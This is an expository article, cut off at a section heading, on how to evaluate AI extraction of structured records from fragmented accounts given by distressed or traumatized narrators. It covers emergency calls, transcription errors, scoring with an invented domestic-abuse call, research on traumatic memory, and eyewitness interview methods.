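# Evaluating AI information extraction from distressed, fragmented or traumatized narrators

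## What extraction from a difficult account involves

Information extraction turns ordinary language into a structured record made of named fields that each hold one fact. When the text describes an event, the fields answer the questions who, when, where, what, why and how (Zhang and Han, 2025, *Enhancing pre-trained language model by answering natural questions for event extraction*). Large language models now extract information from speech as well as documents, and some of that speech comes from people who are frightened, injured or recalling something terrible. An account is what such a person says or writes about an event on one occasion.

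The narrators include callers to emergency services and crisis lines, asylum applicants, witnesses to crimes, and survivors who give testimony years afterwards. Their accounts often come out of order, with gaps and contradictions, partly because distress affects memory and partly because of the conditions in which they speak. A dispatcher needs an address from the resulting record within seconds, while an asylum caseworker or a barrister may read it months later and hold the narrator to its wording. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reported that 42% of 911 centers in the United States use, pilot or evaluate AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. Seattle's fire department has run an AI system on all 911 medical calls since December 2023, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026).

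Suppose a woman rings the emergency number on a Wednesday because her former partner, Daniel, is sitting in his car outside her building. He attacked her earlier in the week. She starts with the car, goes back to an argument about keys, then jumps to her ribs, which hurt when she breathes. She says the attack happened on Tuesday, then a minute later corrects this to Monday, because that was the day she took the children to her mother's, where they still are. Early in the call she says Daniel had a knife. Near the end the call-taker asks about weapons, and she says she didn't see one. She gives the street and building number, but not the flat number or Daniel's surname.

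### From the event to the record

Memory is the first stage at which the knife can be lost from the account or added to it. The woman may never have seen Daniel's hands. He may have told her he had a knife, and by Wednesday she may have come to remember seeing it. Software that has only the call can't detect or correct this.

People also leave things out when they give their account, because nobody asks, because someone else is in the room, or because they fear what will follow. The College of Policing's *Initial contact*, guidance for police in England and Wales, says that victims of domestic abuse may fear losing their children and further violence, among other things. How a question is asked also affects the answer. In *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, a researcher who accompanied police watched an officer record "no" for injury, stalking and jealousy. The victim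 had answered no to those questions, but had disclosed things elsewhere in the same conversation that suggested otherwise.

Then the sound of the call has to become text. Software for automatic speech recognition does this, and the usual measure of its quality is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words that transcription software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from police body-camera audio, which has noise and overlapping voices. In a passage of 484 spoken words, the software replaced 84, dropped 46 and added 27, an error rate of 32.4%.

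A reader can't tell from a rate like that which words are wrong. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give the example "I was at home". Replacing one word can make it "He was at home", and adding one can make it "I was not at home", but both versions have an error rate of 25%. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper, on thirteen young British men chatting in a quiet room with microphones at their necks. About 10% of the content still came out wrong. Of the replacement words and phrases, 88.5% changed the original meaning, and 26.5% changed it but still made sense and sounded like the original, so a person checking the transcript could easily miss them. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The software also wrote words in 57 of the 69 places where the researchers could not make out the speech.

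About 30% of the dropped passages fell at hesitations, repetitions and interruptions. This suggests that parts of an account may also be dropped when callers sob and start again, but none of the men in the study was describing an attack, and the study has no figure for distressed speech.

Extraction itself starts from the transcript. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) formally define the task for patients' phone calls, which their company, Hippocratic AI, handles with voice agents. A call is a sequence of utterances D = (u₁, …, u_T). A form is a list of K pairs (q_k, τ_k), each a question and the type of answer it takes, such as a name or a phone number. The output is a record y = (y₁, …, y_K), in which each y_k is either a value of type τ_k or ⊥, which means the field stays empty. In the researchers' experience, the task is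 difficult because answers arrive in fragments, off script, and sometimes change later in the call.

Three kinds of mistake matter most in extraction. An omission is a fact in the account that never reaches the record. A fabrication is a value that nothing in the account supports. A false resolution is one value entered as settled where the account left two in conflict, and language models are prone to it. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) planted two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 words and asked models for the answer. Almost every reply gave one and left out the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, which discouraged any mention of the conflict, but most conflicts still went unmentioned in the trials that dropped that instruction. A form with a single box for "weapon" restricts a model much as that instruction did.

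People make these mistakes as well. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared recordings of 15 real police interviews with the statements that officers wrote and witnesses signed. All 15 statements contained errors. The share of coded details left out ranged from under 1% to 52%, and 13 statements contained something the witness had never mentioned. One witness had said they "couldn't hear what was being said", but in the signed statement they recalled the conversation. The sample is small and most of the cases were thefts, so it reflects ordinary police work more than trauma. Still, the study shows that a human-written record is a poor benchmark for software unless somebody checks it against the recording.

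Mukherjee and colleagues had reviewers check a random 2.5% of their production calls. Of the calls with a form error, the reviewers traced 60% to speech recognition or the surrounding software and 40% to the extraction model. These figures come from a vendor evaluating its own product on health-care calls with a scripted form. Still, a test that gave the model clean, typed text would have missed many of these errors. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) reports an older result that points the same way. GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026, exactly matched the correct symptoms less than 40% of the time when it worked from machine transcripts of emergency medical conversations.

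### Faithfulness and accuracy

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source and factuality as agreement with the world. For accounts, the corresponding distinction is between faithfulness to the account and accuracy about the event. Suppose the woman first said Tuesday and then corrected herself to Monday, but the attack really took place on Tuesday. A record that gives Monday is faithful but inaccurate. A record that gives Tuesday is accurate by luck, but it is still a failure of extraction because it misses her correction.

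A test has to state whether it measures accuracy or faithfulness, because most tests can only measure one. Accuracy is measurable where researchers staged the event or have independent evidence of it. Elsewhere, a score can only measure faithfulness to what the narrator said. Milne and colleagues' coding measures faithfulness, counting a detail as consistent if it appears in both interview and statement, whether or not it is true. The College of Policing warns that perpetrators sometimes ring the police themselves to make counter-allegations, and a faithful record of such a call would include their false claims. An investigator needs that record intact because it is evidence of what the caller said. If a system silently corrected callers' statements, some of its changes would be right, but nobody could tell which.

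Faithfulness can be judged against the transcript or the audio, and it may or may not cover omissions. If a transcript has "gun" where the narrator said "gum", annotators working from it will give full marks to a model that records a gun, so they need to hear the audio. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions given to a language model that judged the faithfulness of clinical notes in production. The instructions told it not to flag information that was in the conversation but missing from the note. Under that rule, a record that left out a knife the narrator mentioned would pass.

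Outside knowledge is another grey area. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes statements that contradict a document, statements that are fabricated, and statements that general knowledge supports but the document alone doesn't. A postcode that software looks up from the woman's street address fits the third category. She never said it, but it would be harsh to score it as an invention.

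### Interviewing, assessing risk and judging credibility

Extraction works on an existing account, while interviewing produces the account and can change the memory behind it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), witnesses questioned by a chatbot formed more false memories than those who filled in a survey or were asked no misleading questions, probably in part because the chatbot confirmed wrong answers. An extraction model that only reads a transcript can introduce errors into the record but can't alter the witness's memory. Voice agents can do both, because they question the speaker as they extract. Mukherjee and colleagues' system reads sensitive values back to the caller and commits only those the caller confirms. This works well for a phone number, but asking a witness "He had a knife, is that right?" is a leading question.

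Assigning a diagnosis or a risk level is a judgement based on facts, often including some from outside the call. The College of Policing's checklist for domestic abuse calls has handlers collect the location, the parties' identities, injuries, weapons and the safety of children, then search police systems for earlier incidents and court orders. If a system outputs only "high risk", a tester can't tell whether it extracted the caller's mention of a knife or reached the right level some other way, so the extracted facts need their own score.

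Extraction does not include judging credibility. The woman contradicted herself about the weapon, and the record should include that, but someone else should decide whether it makes her less believable. According to the College of Policing's guidance, victims may seem highly distressed or very calm, and neither is a measure of how serious the situation is. Its checklist for handlers still includes the caller's demeanour and any background noise. Handlers can record that a caller is crying without drawing conclusions from it.

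Poor extraction can still harm the person giving the account. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes how defence barristers could cross-examine a witness on differences between her evidence in court and a statement generated by a language model. The software's error would then damage her credibility.

### The reference record and its status labels

Scoring a system requires a reference record, often called the gold standard, that shows what a correct extraction looks like. It usually takes people a good deal of time to produce. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) needed 67.9 hours of annotation for 35 business documents. Its scoring also separates fields that a system left out from fields it marked as empty, to distinguish omission, which loses true information, from fabrication, which adds false information.

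When information is extracted from a distressed person's account, each field needs a status label that marks its value as stated, denied, uncertain, corrected, contradicted or never mentioned. Without these labels, "no children at the address" and "nobody mentioned children" both leave the field blank. Medical language processing has long used similar labels. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) sorts each finding in a clinical document into present, absent, possible, hypothetical, or true of someone else (as in "her mother has breast cancer"). That scheme has no label for a value that the speaker took back or contradicted.

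*ClinicalBench* (2026) found that 618 of 3,943 links to clinical facts in 43 patients' records, or 15.7%, were to facts not plainly present. Software that ignores status and treats every mention as present can therefore label at most 84.3% correctly on a set with that mix. The benchmark's classifier was also worse at labelling possible findings than absent ones, with F1 scores (explained below) of 0.67 and 0.97, though it had only 15 possible findings.

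### Scoring the call

Here is the reference record for the woman's call, beside the output of an imaginary system.

| Field | Reference value | Status | System's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of attack | Monday | Corrected | Tuesday | Wrong, old value |
| Attacker's relationship to caller | Former partner | Stated | Former partner | Right |
| Attacker's first name | Daniel | Stated | Daniel | Right |
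| Attacker's surname | None | Never mentioned | Blank | Correctly blank |
| Street and building | As given | Stated | As given | Right |
| Flat number | None | Never mentioned | 4 | Fabrication |
| Injury | Painful ribs | Stated | Painful ribs | Right |
| Weapon | Knife / none seen | Contradicted | Knife | False resolution |
| Children at the address | No | Denied | No | Right |
| Where the attacker is now | In a car outside | Stated | In a car outside | Right |

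Seven of the ten fields, including the corrected day, have one clear value. One has conflicting values, and the account gives no value for the other two. The system filled nine fields and got six right.

Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, here 6/9, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the values to be found that the system found. There were eight, because the conflict over the weapon is itself something to find, so recall is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would:

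F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

That number depends on choices that often go unexplained when scores are published. A tester who accepts "knife" because the woman did say it would report 0.82. One who drops the weapon field because it has no single right answer would report 0.80. A business-document benchmark with the same name as Ferguson and colleagues' *ExtractBench* (2026) credits correct blanks and counts every single-value field in both precision and recall. By that rule, the blank surname earns a point and the system scores 7/10 on both measures. An entirely empty form would score 2/10, whereas the first method gives it a recall of zero.

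The caller did say "Tuesday", so a scorer who only checks whether each value appears somewhere in the transcript would mark that day as supported. Self-correction is common enough in ordinary speech that *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue systems, includes speakers who name a time and immediately revise it when discussing things like appointments and shopping lists. The woman corrected herself a minute later, after talking about other matters.

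Unless the scorer weights errors differently, F1 also counts every wrong value equally, however serious its consequences. If the system had left the day, the weapon and the flat number blank, it would still have found the same six facts, and its F1 would have risen to 0.86. Leaving out the flat number would have helped most in practice, because an invented one can send officers to a stranger's door while Daniel is still outside. The wrong day could be corrected later, when someone takes a statement.

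## What distress and trauma do to memory and telling

The woman on the phone may remember Monday's attack poorly, or she may remember it well but be unable to put it in order while Daniel sits outside. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far frightening events damage memory, and much of their evidence comes from people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people keep reliving a traumatic event and avoid reminders of it. Some researchers hold that trauma fragments memories. Others hold that people remember trauma clearly, often more clearly than they would like. This matters for extraction because it affects which facts a truthful narrator can supply, and in what form.

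### Two views of traumatic memory

Dual representation theory, which the psychologist Chris Brewin developed with colleagues, explains flashbacks, in which a person involuntarily relives the sights or pain of an event as though it were happening now. According to Brewin (2025), in *Key concepts, methods, findings, and questions about traumatic memories*, the brain normally stores an experience in two linked forms. Sensation-based memory holds images and bodily feelings from the person's own viewpoint. Contextualized memory holds the time and place, and people can deliberately search it and put it into words. Extreme fear narrows attention and reduces activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that organizes memories of events. The brain still stores the images, but with weaker links to time and place. A reminder can later bring back an image without its context, while a person who tries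 to describe the event finds gaps.

*Coherence, Disorganization, and Fragmentation in Traumatic Memory Reconsidered* (Brewin, 2016) describes an influential early study by Foa, Molnar and Cashman (1995). They asked rape survivors in a treatment trial to close their eyes, imagine the attack happening again and describe it in as much detail as possible. They then split each transcript into short utterances, coding repetitions, unfinished thoughts and speech fillers as fragmentation, and utterances that implied confusion or disjointed thinking as disorganization.

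Several psychologists, including David Rubin, Dorthe Berntsen and Richard McNally, reject the idea that trauma memories are fragmented. They hold that strong emotion strengthens memory, and that unwanted memories intrude because they are so strong. Berntsen and Rubin devised the Centrality of Event Scale, a questionnaire that asks how far an event has become part of a person's identity and a reference point for the rest of life. In *Scientific Evidence Versus Outdated Beliefs* (2016), Rubin, Berntsen and colleagues report that people with higher scores also have more PTSD symptoms, in groups including students, combat veterans and women with histories of childhood sexual abuse. They argue that a memory so central to someone's life story can't be poorly integrated.

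Brewin replies that clinical theories never denied the importance of the event. A woman may regard an attack as the turning point of her life and still be unable to say how she got from the kitchen to the hall. This reply is persuasive for extraction because the fields of a record depend on the sequence of events, which the Centrality of Event Scale doesn't measure.

### How researchers measure fragmentation

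Trained raters can code a transcript utterance by utterance, as Foa's team did, or score the account as a whole. Researchers can also ask narrators whether they agree with statements such as "My memory comes to me in pieces with missing bits". Software is cheaper. It counts words from fixed lists, treating "because", for instance, as a sign of connected thinking, or compares the meanings of neighbouring sentences. *The relationship between language features and PTSD symptoms*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 5,706 patients, includes only two that used manual coding. Word counts measure vocabulary but reveal little about whether the story is in order.

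These methods often disagree. Giuliani, Sharp and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Validation of Manual and Automated Methods for Extracting Trauma Memory Features*, applied all of them to accounts from 407 children and teenagers treated in hospital emergency departments in South Africa and the United Kingdom. A thesis that covers this comparison, *Testing trauma memory as a predictor of post traumatic stress*, reports no convergence between the features of the narratives and the young people's own ratings of their memories. Careless coding is an unlikely explanation, because three raters coded every account and agreed well with one another. A child may feel that a memory is fragmented and still give a coherent account of it.

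Reed, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues (2024), in *Trauma Memory Characteristics and Neurocognitive Performance in Youth Exposed to Single-Event Trauma*, compared 29 young people with PTSD and 40 who had been through trauma without developing it. The groups again differed on a questionnaire about memory quality, with a median score of 34 in the PTSD group and 17 in the other, but the coded disorganization of their spoken accounts was almost identical, at −0.25 and −0.24. The PTSD group did mention more sensations (a median of 4.8% of utterances, against 2.7%), and their stories had a less clear beginning, middle and end. With groups this small, the researchers could reliably detect only medium to large differences.

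The wording of a measure also affects the result. Brewin and Field's *Meta-Analysis Shows Trauma Memories in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Lack Coherence* (2024) pooled the studies. People with PTSD scored clearly higher on measures of disorganization, but the difference was close to zero on measures of coherence. Brewin concludes that disorganization and coherence are not opposites. An account can have a setting and a logical structure and still break down for several sentences at the worst moment.

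The instructions given to narrators also affect what they tell. Brewin notes that people with PTSD become practised at giving family, acquaintances and the police a summary that skips the most painful moments. He argues that Rubin's team collected accounts of that kind, while Foa's instructions pushed people into the painful detail. Rubin and colleagues answer that 21 of their 28 measures assessed neighbouring clauses or smaller units, where Brewin expects the damage to show. Both sides cite a 2010 study by Jelinek and colleagues that looked directly at the worst moments. Rubin's team point out that those passages contained more organized thoughts than the rest of the account. Brewin points out that, among people with PTSD, they also contained more unfinished thoughts and more present tense. Both observations can be true of the same passage, and a system extracting facts from it would have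 to handle the unfinished thoughts.

### What the tests show

Rubin and colleagues tested whether trauma breaks up memory in PTSD. People with PTSD might tell all stories less coherently, so the researchers looked for a wider gap between trauma stories and other stories in people with PTSD than in people without it. They collected accounts of traumatic, positive and important events from 60 adults who had been through trauma, half of whom had PTSD. None of the 28 measures showed this pattern. Half of the measures would have needed more than about 640 participants to show it reliably, which suggests that any effect on them is tiny.

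Brewin's evidence comes from six studies that used independent raters. All six found more fragmentation or disorganization in people with PTSD or acute stress disorder, its short-term counterpart, than in healthy people, with an average difference of 0.72 standard deviations. Rubin's team objected that his review had missed five studies that found no such difference. Two other reviews, of 19 and 22 studies, had called the evidence inconclusive. The 2024 meta-analysis is the most careful attempt to reconcile these results, but one of the main parties to the dispute carried it out.

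Tests on people without a PTSD diagnosis mostly find little evidence that trauma makes memories less coherent. In *The Coherence of Analogue Traumatic and Nontraumatic Memories Over Repeated Recall*, volunteers watched traumatic or ordinary films and described them over five days, and the researchers found little evidence that the traumatic memories were incoherent. In *Differential effects of poor recall and memory disjointedness on trauma symptoms*, 60 volunteers saw a traumatic film and 30 saw a neutral one. Those who saw the traumatic film remembered it better but felt that its worst moments were more disjointed. Brewin and Field fairly object that films shown to healthy people can't test a theory about PTSD. Among about 350 participants in *Autobiographical memory coherence in emotional disorders*, those above the cut-off for PTSD were 0.21 standard deviations less coherent, a small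 difference that could have been due to chance. That study rated coherence, and Brewin also expects little difference on that kind of measure.

The evidence supports the claim that detailed accounts by people with PTSD contain local breaks. It gives little support to the broader claim that trauma makes whole accounts incoherent. Rubin's stricter test matters for explaining PTSD but much less for extraction, because a system would have to process fragmented accounts even if people with PTSD told every story that way.

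### Stress during the event

Fear can affect recall even in people without PTSD. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) pooled studies that compared witnesses under high and low stress. High stress worsened both identification and recall, with a small to moderate average effect size of −0.31 for each. The effect was larger when researchers staged a crime than when they caused stress in other ways. It was also larger when the culprit was in the line-up than when he was absent, so stress mainly made witnesses miss the right person. Later studies of identification have had mixed results.

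Experiments can't ethically frighten people as much as a real attack does, so a study of soldiers in survival training is valuable. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) tested soldiers' memory of the people who had interrogated them. Those who went through the most stressful form of interrogation remembered their interrogator worst. Officers who were absolutely certain of their choice were also no more likely to be right than those with some doubt, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025).

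Stress tends to impair memory for peripheral details more than for central ones, such as the thing that caused the fear. A witness may remember a weapon and forget the colour of the door behind it. This is only a tendency, since the soldiers remembered their interrogators poorly even though an interrogator is a central detail of an interrogation.

In *Reduced Memory Coherence for Negative Events*, Bisby, Burgess and Brewin (2020) describe work in which healthy volunteers learned events that each combined a person, a place and an object. The volunteers tended to remember all of a neutral event or none of it. When an event included something upsetting, such as an injured person, they remembered its parts more independently of one another. People remember upsetting items well, but their memory for how those items relate to other items and to the setting is weaker. The paper also cites a study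 of firefighters whose memory for emergency calls grew steadily worse as the stress of the call increased.

Weak links between remembered details are a particular problem for structured records, because a form ties facts together. The woman might correctly remember a knife and an incident on Monday, but be wrong that the knife was part of that incident and not an earlier argument. A system that accurately enters both details in the same record will then wrongly place the knife in Monday's incident.

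### Distress while telling

In laboratory experiments, acute stress during recall can also make it harder to retrieve memories that would otherwise be available. An emergency caller may therefore know more than she can say at that moment.

Recalling a trauma can also make a person relive it. Hellawell and Brewin had people with PTSD write an account of their trauma and then mark the passages they wrote during flashbacks. Brewin reports that those passages contained more sensory words and more mentions of death, and that the flashbacks often interfered with the writing. In *Capturing Intrusive Re-experiencing in Trauma Survivors’ Daily Lives Using Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a handheld device prompted survivors to recall their trauma deliberately. For those with PTSD, the event felt as vivid and present during deliberate recall as in their unwanted memories. A call-taker's question might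 make the event feel that way too.

Vividness doesn't guarantee accuracy. In another experiment that Brewin describes, people with PTSD tried to pick out phrases from their own written accounts when these were mixed with phrases from other people's. They recognized 96% of their own phrases when they had a flashback both while writing and during the test. But when somebody else's words set off a flashback, they wrongly claimed them as their own 71% of the time, compared with 19% when there was no flashback.

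Some narrators avoid the memory, which can make their accounts short and calm. Time since the event also matters. *Personal Narratives in Trauma-Related Disorders* cites some studies in which accounts were incomplete and fragmented straight after the event and more coherent later. Emergency calls come soon after the event, while an asylum interview may take place after months of retelling.

Most of the narrative studies, however, collected long, uninterrupted accounts. Giuliani and colleagues removed the interviewers' words, left out answers to follow-up questions and dropped any account under 50 words. They had the isiXhosa accounts translated into English before coding them. Their findings may therefore miss breaks caused by interruptions or by a hurried conversation in a second language.

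### What a system will meet

These findings suggest some features that a system should expect in accounts from distressed people. For each feature, the table gives an invented example from the woman's call and the mistake it could lead to.

| Feature | In the woman's account | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | "Then I'm on the floor" | The system supplies a push or a fall |
| Jump in time | Keys, then ribs, then the car outside | Facts from two days merge into one event |
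| Present tense for the past | "He's got hold of my arm" | The record shows an attack in progress |
| Repetition | "He kicked me, he kicked me" | One kick becomes two |
| Unfinished thought | "He had the, he was going to" | The system guesses the missing word |
| Sensory detail without context | "I could smell petrol" | No field takes it, or it joins the wrong event |
| Flat or absent emotion | An even voice throughout | A reader or system underestimates the danger |

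The evidence is stronger for some features of trauma narratives than for others. *The relationship between posttraumatic stress symptoms and narrative structure* cites a study of road accident survivors in which repetitions and out-of-order utterances predicted more severe PTSD later. Ronayne (2014) found that people's memories of trauma contained fewer references to space than their other negative memories, and that people with more PTSD symptoms used the present tense more. An account of trauma may therefore be weakest on location, which is the first thing a dispatcher needs.

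Direct evidence on flat emotion is more limited. In Reed and colleagues' study, the median share of utterances expressing a negative feeling in accounts of a traumatic event was 1.4% for people with PTSD and 1.5% for people without it. Giuliani and colleagues write that cultural norms in some South African communities may discourage people from talking about distress. A system that looks for emotional words will therefore miss many people who are suffering.

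The present tense is the most dangerous feature of this call. Daniel really is outside, but the account also uses the present tense for things that happened on Monday. It would be correct to record "He's got hold of my arm" as "stated", yet the record would still mislead a dispatcher unless it also dated the act.

### Fragments as evidence of trauma or lying

A fragmented account is weak evidence of PTSD, even if Brewin is right that people with and without PTSD differ in fragmentation by 0.72 standard deviations. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen person with PTSD will give a more fragmented account than a randomly chosen person without it about 69% of the time. Roughly 15% of children develop PTSD after a traumatic event, according to research that Giuliani and colleagues cite. Among 1,000 such children, a cut-off halfway between the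 two group averages would pick out 96 of the 150 with PTSD and 306 of the 850 without it, so only about 24% of those picked out would have PTSD.

Software has not done better from the words alone. In *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives*, Giuliani, Sharp and colleagues (2025) trained models on accounts from 400 young people to predict how severe their symptoms were. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored −0.05, slightly worse than guessing the average. A simpler statistical model scored about 0, but reached 0.57 on the British accounts when it was also given the children's own ratings of their memories. Part of that gain may come from children answering the memory and symptom questionnaires in a similar way. Current models are far stronger than RoBERTa,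 but they can't predict severity from the words alone if the words don't reflect it.

*Randomized Trial on the Effects of a Group EMDR Intervention* summarizes several small treatment studies in which fragmentation often didn't fade as people recovered, which suggests that it isn't closely tied to the disorder. Fragments are also common in untroubled speech. The young men chatting in a quiet room in Harrington and colleagues' study hesitated and repeated themselves.

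Fragments don't show that someone is lying, either. They would be evidence of lying only if liars produced more of them than truthful people do, and none of these studies compared true accounts with invented ones. The studies do show that truthful people forget. The firefighters had attended the incidents they struggled to recall, and the soldiers had met the interrogators they failed to recognize. A fluent account is also weak evidence of truthfulness, because it may be a rehearsed version that leaves out the worst part.

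Brewin warns that juries may wrongly expect memories to be lucid, detailed and complete. A system could strengthen that expectation by smoothing out an account. If the woman says she doesn't remember how she got to the floor, a record that says only that Daniel pushed her makes her account sound more certain than it was.

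## Interview experiments in which the event is known

Most studies of trauma narratives can't establish whether an account is true, because nobody else recorded the event. The staged-event experiment is the only design in common use that measures how accurately people report an event. Psychologists who study witnesses script or film an incident, show it to volunteers, and compare what the volunteers report with what happened.

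### From film to score

In *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, Coral Dando, Rachael Dando and colleagues (2026) describe a typical experiment with 149 adults. Each watched a 56-second film in which two people walk into a shop and run out about 20 seconds later, with the owner chasing them and shouting. Forty-eight hours later, one of six interviewers questioned each witness. The interviewers didn't know what the researchers expected to find, and they followed a script word for word. They asked for everything the witness could remember and didn't interrupt. Then they went back over the topics the witness had raised, in the same order, asking the witness to tell, explain or describe more. They asked about nothing else, so that they couldn't introduce details of their own.

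Coders then compare a transcript of each interview with a list of what the event contained. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, illustrate their categories with a table that has a single white cup on it. A witness who mentions a white cup is correct, and one who mentions a black cup is incorrect. One who adds a phone that was never there has confabulated it. (A confabulation is the witness's own error, whereas a fabrication in a record comes from whoever or whatever did the extraction.)

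Coders usually score units smaller than a sentence. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, a witness who says a woman "was wearing a blue jumper" gets one correct point for the jumper and one incorrect point for the colour, because the jumper was burgundy. Coders in that study also marked a detail incorrect if the witness put it at the wrong point in the sequence. They ignored opinions, such as a remark that someone looked aggressive.

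Two figures come out of this:

accuracy rate = correct details / all details reported

completeness = correct details / all details on the coders' list

Accuracy and completeness work like precision and recall, with the event as the reference, and they can differ widely. In Dando and Adam's *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), one group of witnesses interviewed a week after a mock event got 85% of their reported details right but covered only 34% of the 111 items on the study's list. Completeness also depends on how the list is made. The list in *The way we remember and report* grew to 867 items because the main coder added details as witnesses mentioned them. Of those, 532 described people and only 65 described the surroundings, so a witness could score well by remembering clothes while saying little about where the event took place.

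A second coder repeats part of the work as a check. In the stammering study, the two coders' counts of correct or incorrect details in 12 transcripts had an intraclass correlation of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *The way we remember and report* instead compared the coders' individual judgements and found a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counts can match even when coders disagree about particular details, because the disagreements can cancel out. A structured record needs each field to be right, so kappa is the more useful check for extraction.

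Staged events could also help testers separate a witness's errors from a system's, provided they have a reference record of the interview as well as a film of the event. If a witness wrongly said a jumper was blue, software that accurately recorded the statement would score worse against the film alone than software that left out the colour.

### The cognitive interview

Much of this research has tested the cognitive interview, which the American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for cooperative witnesses. The original version has four instructions:

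- Return to the scene in your mind, including the surroundings and how you felt. People remember more when the cues available at recall resemble those present during the event.
- Report everything, even partial or apparently trivial details. Witnesses otherwise leave out what they assume the police don't need, and a minor detail can bring back a more important one.
- Tell the events in a different order, such as backwards. This makes it harder to fill gaps with expectations about how a robbery usually goes.
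- Describe the event from someone else's position. This may offer another route to the same memory, although it can also invite guessing.

Fisher and Geiselman's later, enhanced version also asks interviewers to build rapport, let the witness control the pace, and fit their questions to the witness's train of thought.

*The cognitive interview* (Köhnken et al., 1999) pooled 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Witnesses gave many more correct details in a cognitive interview than in a control interview (Cohen's d = 0.87, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations) and somewhat more incorrect ones (d = 0.28). The accuracy rate hardly changed, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in control interviews. The gain in correct details was larger when researchers staged the event live than when they showed a film, and larger still when interviewees had taken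 part in the event. The enhanced version of the cognitive interview produced more errors than the original.

Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, reviewed 25 years of research on the method, covering 65 experiments in 57 published articles, and again found that it elicits more correct details but also more errors. An extraction system that records these interviews faithfully will therefore record more false statements too. If its records of cognitive interviews contain more factual errors than its records of short ones, the difference may come entirely from the narrators.

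The self-administered interview shows the same trade-off more clearly. Its written instructions lead witnesses through a similar process without an interviewer, for incidents with too many witnesses to question at once. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020) found that witnesses who used it reported about 23 more correct details and about 3 more incorrect ones than those who simply wrote down what they remembered. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with the interview. Horry and colleagues suggest that the instructions make people more willing to report memories they are less sure of. If so, some of the extra details are uncertain, and a record should preserve every "I think" the witness attached to them.

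Witnesses who had completed the form also gave fuller and slightly more accurate accounts later. Two of the review's five authors helped devise the form, though they give it away free. Studies involving its developers didn't get significantly different results from other studies. The advantage in correct details was small and uncertain (d = 0.21) in the three comparisons where the other witnesses also received structured prompts. This suggests detailed prompting of any kind may account for much of the gain.

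These methods may suit distressed narrators less well. Horry and colleagues describe mental reinstatement and the instruction to report everything as the most effective parts of the cognitive interview. But Dando and colleagues warn that mentally returning to the scene can provoke vivid imagery and intrusive memories in traumatized people. They tested two alternatives in which witnesses made their own memory cues. Witnesses who first drew whatever reminded them of the event gave 26% more correct information than those whom an interviewer guided back to the scene, with 34% fewer errors. Witnesses who instead said the first words that came to mind gave 11% more, with 22% fewer errors. The volunteers had watched a short film, so the experiment can't show whether drawing is less distressing for someone who was attacked.

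### How questions shape answers

The wording of a question can change what a witness reports. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "contacted" or "hit".

Sun and colleagues list the main question types that researchers distinguish in interviews with children. The examples below apply them to the woman whose former partner is sitting outside her building.

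| Question type | Example | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me what happened on Monday" | Facts she chose, in her own words |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned some keys. Tell me more about that" | More about something she raised |
| Directive | "Where were you?" | A specific fact, generally accurate |
| Option-posing | "Did he have a weapon?" | A short answer that may be a guess |
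| Suggestive | "He had a knife, didn't he?" | Possibly no more than agreement |

The best-known method for questioning children is the protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer first explains the ground rules, builds rapport and has the child practise by describing an unrelated event. The interviewer then asks about the event under investigation, using open-ended invitations as far as possible. Research that Sun and colleagues cite found that the protocol greatly improves interviews when interviewers also get extensive feedback, but that the improvement can fade quickly once the feedback stops.

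Sun and colleagues' own results are more mixed. They showed 78 children aged six to eight short films of an adult and a child together. Directive and open questions drew out more correct details than other questions (an average of 1.58 against 0.97), but also more incorrect ones (0.18 against 0.12), so about nine in ten details were correct with either kind. Only 28 of roughly 1,300 questions were open, so the experiment is a weak test of invitations.

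An emergency call-taker can't wait for free recall before asking for an address. Many calls will therefore consist largely of directive and option-posing questions, so the accuracy rates from careful research interviews may not apply to them.

### Chatbots as interviewers

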